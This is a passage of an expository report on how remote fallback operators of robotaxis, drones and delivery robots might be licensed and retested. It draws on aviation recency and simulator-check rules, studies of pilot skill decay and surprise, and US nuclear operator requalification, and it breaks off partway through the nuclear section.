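# Licensing and Recurrent Training for Robot Fallback Operators: What Aviation, Nuclear Power and Drone Rules Offer

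## What a fallback operator does and what a licence can guarantee

A fallback operator is a person who must act when a robot or vehicle's autonomous system fails or signals that it needs help. Fallback operators of robotaxis, delivery robots and driverless shuttles work remotely, sometimes from another state, and may go weeks or months without meeting a given kind of problem. Other industries have long relied on people to handle rare problems. An airline pilot must be able to fly with a failed engine, and a reactor operator must be able to handle accidents that few operators ever see. Regulators in these industries use licences, recency rules (which let people serve only if they have performed or trained for the task within a stated period) and proficiency checks (which qualified people must pass again to keep working). Regulators of drones and driverless vehicles are now choosing among the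 same tools. What standard remote robot operators should meet, and how often they should be tested, are still open questions.

An incident in Texas shows what the job can involve. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms, which Texas law forbids. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board described these events in a preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

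The notice gives no reason for the wrong answer. The agent may have had a poor picture, misread the question, or gone months without having to judge a stopped school bus. The board also gave no information on how recently the agent had done so. If months had passed, the agent's training certificate would still have looked the same as on the day it was issued.

The software may well be partly at fault. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 to correct their behaviour around school buses. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 of them because most of the violations had come after the fix, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March.

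### What the remote person controls

SAE International, the engineering society that defined the numbered levels of driving automation, divides driving into three kinds of effort in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is handling the vehicle in traffic, such as choosing a speed, changing lanes or overtaking. Operational effort is making the split-second corrections to steering and brakes that keep a car in its lane or clear of an obstacle.

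Remote driving means controlling a vehicle's motion in real time from a distance. The remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates, watches for hazards and can overrule the automated system. The driver must react as quickly as the traffic requires. In one of SAE International's examples, a delivery vehicle fails and parks itself beside a campus road, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard.

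In remote assistance, the machine controls its own motion. When it meets a situation it cannot manage, the assistant gives it information, permission or a new goal, for instance by drawing a path around roadworks or identifying an object in the lane as an empty bag. The vehicle has often stopped before the assistant sees the request, so the assistant can take longer to answer than a driver could take to brake. However, SAE International's definition sets no response time, and a car stopped in a live lane puts pressure on the assistant to answer quickly.

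Supervision is a looser term. SAE International uses "supervise" only for a driver who watches a driver-assistance feature and corrects it, so in its usage nobody supervises a more automated vehicle. Lawmakers use the word for a person who oversees one or more machines and decides whether they may continue, such as Germany's technical supervisor, who must be able to approve a vehicle's manoeuvres or deactivate it. How fast supervisors must act depends on whether the machine alerts them or they have to notice the problem themselves. *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, from Australia's National Transport Commission, treats remote monitoring separately. This monitoring can cover the vehicle's condition, its occupants and its cargo.

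One person may hold several of these roles in one shift. The standard *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, published by the British standards body BSI, provides for monitoring, assistance and, under very limited conditions, remote driving. These roles require different skills, so a good score in one is weak evidence of competence in another.

The boundaries between the roles are also unsettled. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new rules, allows a remote assistant to alert the automated system that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. BSI (2023), a vocabulary of automated driving, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a submission to the United Nations body that writes international vehicle regulations, counted 19 references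 to remote functions in a regulatory text that defined only one of them, remote termination. This matters for licensing because a legal duty to train or test attaches to a named role, and if the definitions are loose, a company can pick the name with the lighter duty.

Much of the industry regards remote assistance as the lighter role. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) describes it as guidance or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded that the vehicle therefore keeps full responsibility for safe operation, and that frequent calls for help are a business concern rather than a sign of danger. He saw a possible safety problem when a confused vehicle fails to call. The Austin car did call, but it then acted on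 a wrong answer. Although the agent had formally only supplied information, that one-word answer determined whether the car would pass a bus that was loading children, which is hard to describe as anything but a safety decision.

### Level 4 and the safe stop

Level 4 automation does all the driving within set conditions, such as one district of a city, a range of speeds or dry weather, and needs no human to take over there. When something goes wrong, a Level 3 system alerts a person, keeps driving for at least several seconds and relies on that person to respond, whereas a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue. The revised 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* sums up Level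 4 as automated driving with human driving "not needed to mitigate risk". A system that depends even occasionally on a remote person to respond when something goes wrong belongs at Level 3.

In SAE's terms, a Level 4 system performs the "fallback" itself. The fallback operator usually becomes involved afterwards, once the vehicle has stopped.

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains when a process should shut down automatically. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If failure unfolds within seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures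 that unfold at speeds between these two, a person can gain time with overlearned manual responses, which require frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

A robotaxi on a city street mostly fits the first case, but a drone in the air does not, and neither does a two-legged robot carrying a load downstairs, which may fall if it cuts power. Machines like these may again require fast, practised human reactions.

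When the stop does work, the human task becomes slower and depends more on judgement. A separate NTSB notice describes how a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a child in Santa Monica, California, and braked to a halt in its lane almost immediately. The child had minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had to understand the scene, talk to the right people and choose a safe moment to move the car, none of which required quick manual control.

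The operator's work still carries risk after the vehicle stops. In Austin the car was already stationary, and the danger came from letting it move again. A test for this work would have to focus mainly on the decision to restart.

### Five things "qualified" can mean

Companies and regulators call people "qualified" on different grounds. AVSC's 2019 guidance for test drivers who ride inside automated cars lists several separately: driver selection, basic driver training, training on the automated system, initial driving on public roads, and periodic re-evaluation and training. A licence from a public authority is another ground. For remote staff, this section compares five kinds of evidence of qualification.

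| Ground for "qualified" | What it can show | What it leaves open about today |
|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement, such as a driving licence or a medical | The person had the background to begin | Whether they can do this job at all |
| Initial training | They learned the procedures and coped with the practised cases | How much they retain, and how they handle other cases |
| Licence | An authority accepted them and can withdraw permission | Their performance since the examination, unless renewal requires a new one |
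| Recency rule | They did or trained the task within the stated period | How well they did it, and whether the hard cases came up |
| Repeated proficiency check | They met a standard on the tested cases, on the day | Untested cases, and attention late in a dull shift |

Initial training can leave gaps that a course certificate doesn't show. In a European trial of remote train driving, trainees picked up the basic skills quickly but had trouble with situational awareness, judging distances and braking to a target point, according to Europe's Rail's *D38.1 Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026). Braking to a target is a core part of a train driver's job, so an employer could learn very little from a pass mark that averaged it with the easier skills.

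A licence mostly adds accountability. If the authority is independent, someone with no stake in the staffing roster has reviewed the evidence of competence, and the authority can withdraw the licence when things go wrong. Both are worth having, but neither makes the holder any better at the task eight months later.

Recency rules deal with time directly, but they count exposure, so their effect depends on which exposure they count. An assistant who spends every shift advising cars about double-parked vans is up to date in the job but may not have seen a school bus with its stop arms out since the previous spring. This person would meet a recency rule written for the job as a whole but not one written for that type of request. That is the attraction of task-specific certification, which is approval to handle one named type of task or request.

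The proficiency check comes closest to measuring present ability. However, the examiner chooses only a handful of cases, and the candidate arrives rested, alert and aware of being watched. The check can show that a person is able to recognise a rare hazard, but not that they will do so in the sixth hour of a quiet night.

The researchers Khastgir and Kim have pointed out that there are no agreed global standards for training, licensing or assessing remote operators, as Future Transport News reported in *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*. AVSC (2026) has since published a voluntary best practice for remote assistants that covers qualification, assessment after training, and recurrent and remedial training.

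### Why better automation makes the human's job harder

Bainbridge argued that automation removes the ordinary work through which operators would keep their skills. Writing mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck, she described designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks.

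Manual skill decays without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have begun to control the process like an inexperienced one without knowing it. They then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators are also usually asked to take over because something is already wrong, when they ought to be more skilled than average and under less load.

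Knowledge also declines without practice. People recall facts easily if they use them often, and they learn how a system works by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly forget classroom theory that they don't put into practice. Operators also need a feel for the system's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get one. A remote assistant who opens a video feed from an unfamiliar street doesn't have that time to prepare.

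Having the operator watch continuously in the meantime doesn't help much either. Vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible". Her last irony, which bears on licensing, is that the most successful automated systems rarely need a human operator but may need the greatest investment in training one.

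Her argument rests on other people's studies and leaves open how quickly a given skill fades, which has to be measured. The part about manual control applies closely to remote driving, while the part about knowledge and context applies more to remote assistance. Some robotaxi assistants maintain much of their road sense by driving their own cars to work, but the operator of a warehouse robot's arm gets no similar everyday practice.

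In a fleet, a problem that is rare for each vehicle may not be rare for the person on call. Suppose, for illustration, that one type of request arises once in every 1,000 vehicle-days. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles then produces three a day, and if 150 assistants share them evenly, each handles one about every 50 days. If better software makes these requests ten times rarer and the staff stays the same, each assistant handles one about every 500 days, and the remaining requests are probably harder. The company could cut staff to give each assistant more practice, but it still needs enough people to respond when many cars stop at once.

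Simulators can fill part of the gap, and Bainbridge recommended them, but she cautioned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. The same limit applies to examiners. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies more than specific responses. This makes tests difficult to design, because specific responses are much easier to mark.

Airlines, nuclear plants, drone regulators and the new vehicle rules each handle these difficulties differently, but the same questions apply to all of them. Must everyone who may have to act take the test, or only a responsible manager, with the company answerable for the rest? Does the test cover rare and dangerous cases or the daily routine, and is it taken on the operator's own equipment or a generic version? How often must it be repeated, and is there evidence for that interval? Who marks it, and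 does the examiner's employer lose money when a candidate fails? Must someone who fails stop work that day, or can they finish the shift and book a refresher course?

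## Airline pilots: repeated simulator checks

US airline rules cover most of these questions in a few pages. Every airline pilot must complete scheduled simulator sessions, and much of the testing covers emergencies that few pilots will ever face. A pilot who fails a check may not fly for the airline until they pass one. The system has also existed long enough for researchers to test the pilots trained under it. They have found that pilots handle practised emergencies well when they expect them, but noticeably worse when they don't.

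### What the rules require

Under section 121.441 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, an airline may use a captain only if the captain has completed a proficiency check in the type of aircraft to be flown within the preceding 12 calendar months. The captain must also have completed either another check or an approved simulator course within the preceding 6 calendar months. Captains therefore return to the simulator about every six months, and at least every other visit is a test.

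The current wording about aircraft type took effect on 12 March 2019. *Proficiency checks*, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations in January 2024, still shows the older wording beside it. Under the older wording, a captain qualified on two types could apparently meet the requirement with a check on either.

First officers and other pilots have a lighter schedule. They need a proficiency check or line-oriented flight training every 24 months, and a check or any approved simulator course every 12 months. In line-oriented flight training, a full crew flies a realistic trip in the simulator and deals with problems along the way. As worded, section 121.441 would let a first officer stay current for years on these courses without another formal check, although the first officer may well be flying when an engine fails.

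A check must cover at least the manoeuvres listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Check Requirements*, which include emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. The airline may use a sufficiently realistic simulator instead of the aircraft, and the examiner may waive some items for a pilot who is already current. Because the list is public, an experienced captain has a good idea of what the session will contain.

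If the pilot gets a manoeuvre wrong, the examiner may give extra training on the spot and have the pilot repeat it. A pilot who still cannot perform satisfactorily stops flying for the airline at once. Coaching during the check is a sensible way to train people, but it makes a pass poor evidence of what the pilot could do before the check began.

The examiner is either an inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, or a check pilot. Check pilots are experienced pilots approved by the agency (FAA, *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement*, 2024). The airline must provide enough check pilots and commonly employs them, so failing a pilot often leaves the examiner's own employer with one fewer working pilot. The rules contain some safeguards against leniency. An FAA inspector must watch each new captain on at least one flight. Airlines may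 let fast learners skip some of the required training hours, but they lose that right at any training base where a fifth of the resulting flight checks are failed over six months.

### Recent landings and one captain's year

A separate recency rule requires a pilot to have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the preceding 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator of it. A pilot who falls short must make three more of each under the supervision of a check pilot. According to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, these must include a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest weather minimum that the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot may require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

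In the simulator, the crew must fly each circuit in full. The instructor may not use the repositioning feature to put the aircraft straight back on the approach. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes these sessions as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, who rarely get to land. During the pandemic, airlines sent many domestic pilots to do them too.

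The calendar below follows an imaginary captain who takes parental leave in the autumn.

| Date | What the captain does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January | Takes a proficiency check in the simulator and completes the year's ground training | Both fall due every 12 months |
| April | Flies an ordinary passenger trip under a check pilot's eye | Captains need this "line check" every 12 months |
| July | Completes a simulator course of at least four hours | Six months have passed since the check |
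| 20 August | Makes the last landing before going on leave | Normal flying has supplied the three landings so far |
| 1 December | Returns and makes three supervised take-offs and landings | The preceding 90 days contain none |
| The next January | Takes another proficiency check | December or February would also count as on time |

In December this captain has to handle a simulated engine failure on take-off. A colleague who flew all autumn does not, because ordinary landings satisfy the recency rule. That rule maintains a skill that pilots use on every flight, so they have to practise the others in the simulator. A captain who has not taken the check by the end of the grace month is no longer qualified and needs requalification training.

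The FAA designates certain airports as special because of terrain, obstructions or complicated procedures. Unless the weather is good, a captain may fly to one only if either pilot has landed and taken off there within the past 12 months, or if the captain has studied the airport through approved pictures. This resembles a task-specific certification that expires.

A pilot who has just qualified on an aircraft type must also consolidate the new skills by flying 100 hours on it in normal service within 120 days. An airline can extend the period to 150 days only if the pilot takes refresher training or satisfies a check pilot on a supervised flight. Until a first officer has 100 hours on the type, the captain must make the take-offs and landings in harder conditions, such as a crosswind above 15 knots, unless the captain is a check pilot. A robot fallback operator who passes a course and then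 waits months for a first real case gets no such consolidation.

### Testing pilots before they practise

Airlines can replace much of this fixed schedule by joining the voluntary Advanced Qualification Program (AQP). The FAA created it in 1990, after a task force of government and industry representatives recommended approving training for its content instead of its number of hours. The FAA wrote the programme into its permanent rules in 2005. An airline that joins has to justify each departure from the ordinary rules and show at least an equivalent level of safety.

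The airline starts with a job task analysis, which lists every task and subtask in a pilot's job and the knowledge and skill each requires. It then writes qualification standards, which state the minimum acceptable performance, the flight conditions, and the methods and equipment evaluators will use to test that performance. It designs the lessons only after setting these standards, then tries them out on a small group. Once the programme is running, the airline must keep collecting performance data so that it and the FAA can see whether the training works.

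Under the ordinary rules, eCFR's *Training Program* requires jet pilots to complete 24 hours of recurrent ground instruction unless the regulator approves less. An AQP airline still plans training hours, but its pilots finish when they meet the standard.

AQP also includes a line operational evaluation, in which the crew flies a simulated trip and the evaluator grades their communication and teamwork as well as their flying. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), the agency's guidance to airlines, argues that most accidents result from a chain of small errors over the course of a flight. A conventional check tests manoeuvres one at a time, so no such chain can build up.

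The most useful part of AQP for deciding how often to retest people is a procedure called First Look. At a recurrent session, pilots perform designated tasks before they receive any briefing or practice on them. eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program* describes the aim as detecting "trends of degraded proficiency" that result partly from the length of the interval between sessions. An ordinary check includes briefing and coaching, so it measures what the pilot has just relearned as well as what the pilot retained.

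Suppose 95 per cent of an airline's pilots meet the standard for an aborted take-off at First Look, but only 70 per cent do so for a seldom-used type of approach. The airline then has a reason to schedule the approach more often and keep the aborted take-off at its current frequency. Because pilots know the date of the session and can revise at home, First Look results probably overstate how well they would perform on an ordinary day.

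The programme also requires airlines to produce evidence before they lengthen the interval between evaluations. The training cycle may at first last no more than 24 months, divided into two or more equal periods, each with its own evaluation. With two periods, a pilot is evaluated about once a year. An airline that demonstrates good grounds can extend the cycle to 36 months, which would lengthen the interval to about 18 months.

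Line checks under AQP can be unannounced. An airline that chooses this option must give every captain at least one unannounced check every 24 months, and the number of checks each year must be at least half the number of its captains. This partly addresses the problem of candidates arriving rested and prepared. However, the checks only sample normal flights, because an engine failure can't be staged on a passenger flight to test the captain's response.

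Europe has a related scheme called evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization set out in a 2013 manual. European Union rules let airlines adopt it in place of their traditional recurrent checks. Pilots complete at least six simulator modules over three years. Each module opens with an evaluation in a realistic scenario, and pilots then train on the weaknesses it reveals. Instructors grade competencies such as communication, workload management and manual flying in whatever events the scenario contains. Planners choose those events based largely on industry-wide accident, incident and flight data, whereas an AQP airline starts from an analysis of its own operation.

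The FAA last amended the US recency rule and AQP in June 2024, with its rule on check pilots. As of July 2026, the intervals had not changed since then.

### Air France 447 and the training that followed

In June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals apparently blocked its airspeed probes. The readings briefly disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew could not make sense of the situation, and the aircraft stalled (its wings lost lift) and fell into the ocean with 228 people aboard. *Startle!* (2017), an article by New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, attributes the crash largely to the crew's inability to understand or cope with the conflicting readings.

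The pilots held the licences and ratings that the flight required, but French investigators found that the two co-pilots at the controls had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. At least 13 other crews on the same family of aircraft had experienced a similar loss of airspeed data. Four of those crews did not recognise it, two mistook it for something else, and none connected it with the correct procedure.

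The United States had its own stall accident that year, near Buffalo, New York. The crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during an unexpected stall, when they should have pushed forward. By 2013 several airlines had already begun voluntarily teaching pilots to prevent and recover from such upsets, the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation reported from an industry conference. Paul Kolisch, a captain at Pinnacle Airlines, said at the conference that pilots had always had to train for stalls, yet airlines kept losing aircraft after them.

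In November 2013 the FAA added extended envelope training. Every 24 months, each pilot must practise flying slowly by hand, flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, flying instrument departures and arrivals without the autopilot, and recovering from upsets and a full stall. Pilots must also practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. The rules let a pilot pass a proficiency check in place of other recurrent flight training, but not in place of this training.

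The new training needed better simulators, because a simulator that behaves wrongly in a stall can teach the wrong response. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes how researchers tried three new stall models in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Test pilots who had stalled the real aircraft judged the models first, and then airline pilots flew them.

These changes added training for the known gap, but they could not do the same for whatever unfamiliar failure comes next. Kolisch's remark suggests a further problem, since stalls had been on the syllabus all along.

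### Expected and unexpected emergencies

One explanation is that pilots had practised only the stalls they knew were coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots regularly rehearse: a stall, wind shear close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced these events both in the predictable form used in training and unexpectedly. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists response time, altitude lost, errors and the share of successful recoveries among the measures. When the events were unexpected, the pilots took longer to respond and followed the procedures less correctly.

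Landman and colleagues observed in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) that the 2013 experiment did not check whether the pilots were surprised, and they included such a check in their own experiment. They recruited 20 working airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, briefed them on the standard stall recovery, and had them practise eight upsets. The pilots repeated the last one, a stall at low altitude, until they recovered properly, which took two or three attempts on average.

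Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, in an order that varied between pilots. In one run, the experimenters announced the stall. In the other, they had told the pilot that the session was about spatial disorientation, and just as the stall began they asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure in the surprise run, and their answers and physiological readings confirmed that they were surprised. Distraction may have caused some of the effect, since the rating task drew their eyes away from the instruments.

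These pilots knew the recovery procedure but were slow to recognize that they needed to use it. They had performed it correctly that same day, so forgetting cannot explain their trouble, and more frequent checks would not have helped them much.

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots who startled more severely during simulated events also processed information more slowly. In a study of startle, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that startled pilots may abandon procedures they have learned well. Some experimental evidence suggests that training with unpredictable and varied scenarios prepares pilots better for surprises in flight.

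Remote assistants are less likely to be startled, because they sit in an office and the vehicle usually sends them a request. But they still have to recognise what they are looking at. To test whether an assistant would notice a school bus's stop arm, an examiner would have to include a school bus without warning in an hour of routine requests, because an announced module on school buses would only test whether the assistant knows the rule.

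### Skills that the automation has taken over

Pilots may also lose skills because automation normally flies the aircraft, as Bainbridge predicted. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience and 623 hours in the previous year. Each flew a NASA simulator for about five hours. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

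To test manual control, the researchers took away the autopilot and then also the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only 2 of the 16 pilots practised without these aids at least sometimes. The pilots still coped fairly well. With neither aid, they missed 1 of 48 course assignments, 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments during the arrival. Their worst result came when they had to break off an approach and climb away with the autopilot off but the flight director still on. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 without the flight director.

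Navigation went much worse. The researchers removed the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along its route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All had learned this thoroughly early in their careers, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune and reach a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the flight. Seven misjudged where to abandon the approach by at least two nautical miles, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. One of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without any of these errors.

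The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly switched off the system that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Who cross-checked other instruments | Who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
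| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447, which had crashed five years earlier. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the group had the problem under control after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between 4 and 13 warnings.

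Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better than other pilots on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggested that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. Adding a training module on a rare hazard may therefore not be enough to prepare people for it.

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (correlation 0.76). This fits the idea that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates retain the skill. But the study had 16 participants, and the results would also fit if some pilots were more attentive in everything they did.

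The study has other limits. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred the decline from the pattern of results. In normal operations, two pilots working together with the warning system on would have caught more of the errors.

Manual flying skill may also fade more than the 2014 results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. It compared short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers, who get different amounts of practice. The groups' average deviations from the approach path differed significantly, and the paper concluded that automation erodes fine motor skill. Its larger sample could detect differences that a sample of 16 would miss. Both studies can be right if hand-flying declines somewhat while navigation and diagnosis decline more.

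Remote driving depends on manual control, while remote assistance depends mostly on understanding and judgement. On this evidence, remote assistance relies on the skills that fade more seriously, even though it is seen as the lighter role.

### Whether the checks keep pilots proficient

The usual argument for the system is the safety record. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* credits training with much of the fall in the fatal accident rate, from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 per million over a recent five-year period. Training very probably contributed, but aircraft, engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and collision warnings also improved over the same decades, and the accident rate reflects all of these changes.

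The accident rate alone cannot show whether pilots are getting worse at handling emergencies, because the rate of accidents from mishandled emergencies is the rate of emergencies multiplied by the share that crews mishandle. Suppose crews meet 10 serious emergencies per million flights and mishandle 2 per cent of them, causing 0.2 accidents per million flights. If better engineering halved the number of emergencies, and crews mishandled 3 per cent because they got less practice, the accident rate would still fall to 0.15.

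Accidents are also too rare to show whether one testing interval works better than another. At 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one about every 14 years, so it could not compare 6-month and 12-month checks by counting accidents. Comparing airlines is no easier, because they all have to follow an approved programme of checks, which leaves no untested group.

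Tests of working pilots provide more direct evidence, and the results are less favorable. Rosenkrans (2010), in *Flight Path Management (Expanded Version)*, reported signs that average pilots were weak at monitoring their flight path, breaking off approaches and avoiding stalls, all standard parts of airline training. Au, in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, gave 16 Boeing 737 pilots at a major US airline a tabletop test on five emergency checklists whose opening steps they were supposed to know by heart. Pilots misidentified failures, chose the wrong checklist and made mistakes in the steps. Both Casner experiments and the one by Landman and colleagues also used airline pilots, whom the recurring checks are meant to keep proficient.

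Despite these findings, pilots might do far worse without the checks. No experiment has tested this by leaving airline pilots unchecked for a few years. The pilots in the simulator studies mostly handled announced emergencies well, most likely because they rehearse them regularly. An ordinary check is reasonable evidence that a pilot can perform the listed manoeuvres on request, but weak evidence that the pilot will recognise an unlisted problem during a quiet flight.

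First Look results could show much more about how quickly pilots lose particular skills, since AQP airlines collect them from working pilots at known intervals. The FAA can use them when an airline applies for a longer training cycle. But the rules let airlines ask the agency to withhold AQP data from the public as confidential commercial information, so outsiders may never see the best evidence on how often a pilot needs retesting.

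## Nuclear control-room operators: licences tied to one plant

A reactor operator's job is closer than a pilot's to that of a remote fallback operator. Pilots use some of their skills on every ordinary trip, but reactor operators spend most of their shifts watching a plant run steadily. They must recognise and respond to faults such as a large pipe break or a loss of power to the cooling pumps, but most will only ever face these events in a simulator. They can't rehearse them on the real controls either. When a US plant uses its control panel to practise an emergency, the operators talk through their actions and don't have to touch anything.

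The nuclear rules offer remote assistants more help with maintaining rarely used skills than with making sense of an unfamiliar scene. A reactor crew works together in one room, on one plant that its members know well, and can watch a fault develop from the start, whereas a remote assistant may open a request from any of hundreds of vehicles when a problem is already under way.

### From Three Mile Island to company-run tests

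On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed, but it registered only the signal to close. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, while the pressure fell. The operators had been trained not to let that tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

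The presidential commission that investigated the accident found serious deficiencies in the operators' training. The simulator they trained on could not reproduce a rising level together with falling pressure, so they could not have practised the pattern that confused them.

The training section of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, U.S. Code's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission training authorization* (1983), ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, to set simulator training requirements for new operators and for requalification. Requalification is the continuing training and testing of people who already hold a licence. Congress gave the NRC 12 months, but the NRC published its rule for licensed operators in March 1987, more than three years after the deadline.

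The 1987 rule required training and tests on simulators, and required every operator to pass a written examination and an operating test given by the NRC during each six-year licence. Companies were already testing their own operators, so the NRC's examiners were largely repeating the work. The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) ended these NRC tests. Since then, companies have set, given and marked the requalification tests, and the NRC has inspected how they do it.

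The NRC based this change partly on a trial in late 1991, in which its examiners and the companies' evaluators graded the same crews independently and reached matching results. The examiners also found that the companies' evaluators looked aggressively for weaknesses. This is good evidence that company staff can grade strictly, but weaker evidence of how they grade when no examiner is there, because they knew that federal examiners were grading beside them.

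Of the 42 comments on the proposal, 36 supported dropping the federal test and six opposed it. One supporter said the old system had led plants to rearrange their crews to group together people whose six years were nearly up, which was bad for teamwork. Vermont objected that the federal test had exposed an unsatisfactory training programme at the Vermont Yankee plant. Illinois argued that plants maintained good training because they expected an independent test, and proposed keeping one for all operators every six years alongside inspections.

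The NRC replied that inspectors would have found the faults at Vermont Yankee too, and that it could still examine operators itself if it had cause. It also argued that poor performance usually came from poor training programmes, so inspecting programmes would find problems sooner than examining people one by one. Two-thirds of the programmes it had failed had significant problems with the quality or use of emergency procedures. Some plants had not trained operators on demanding scenarios, or had not retrained them after rewriting the procedures.

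That is a reasonable case for inspecting programmes, but the NRC had learned of these failings by examining operators. Money was also a factor, since the NRC expected to save itself about $1.45 million a year and the industry about $1.24 million.

### What the licence covers and how operators keep it

Under Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Licenses*), an operator's licence currently covers one facility and only the controls that the licence names. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company or the company decides that the operator no longer needs it. Unlike a pilot, who keeps the same licence when changing airlines, a reactor operator who moves to another company's plant has to apply for a new one.

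The NRC is more closely involved in granting the first licence than in later tests. Under *Operators' Licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the company may write and mark the written examination if the NRC approves it beforehand. The company may also prepare the operating test, but NRC examiners give it. An applicant who fails can reapply after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. The NRC may waive the tests for someone with extensive experience at a comparable plant in the previous two years.

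Licensed operators then take back-to-back requalification programmes of up to 24 months each. They sit a written examination in each programme, take an operating test every year and have a medical examination every two years. The written examination samples 14 topics, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. For senior operators, who direct the others, it draws on seven more.

The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the procedure for its inspectors, describes the two parts of the operating test. In the first part, each operator performs at least five tasks, called job performance measures, normally with one evaluator watching. Two take place in the simulator or control room and two in the plant. At least 40 per cent must be "alternate path" tasks, in which the usual method does not work and the operator has to find another approved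 way.

In the second part, the crew works together on at least two simulated events. Each scenario should include two critical tasks, a major disturbance to the plant and at least five malfunctions, one of which occurs after the crew has started its emergency procedures. The faults build on each other, unlike those in a conventional airline check.

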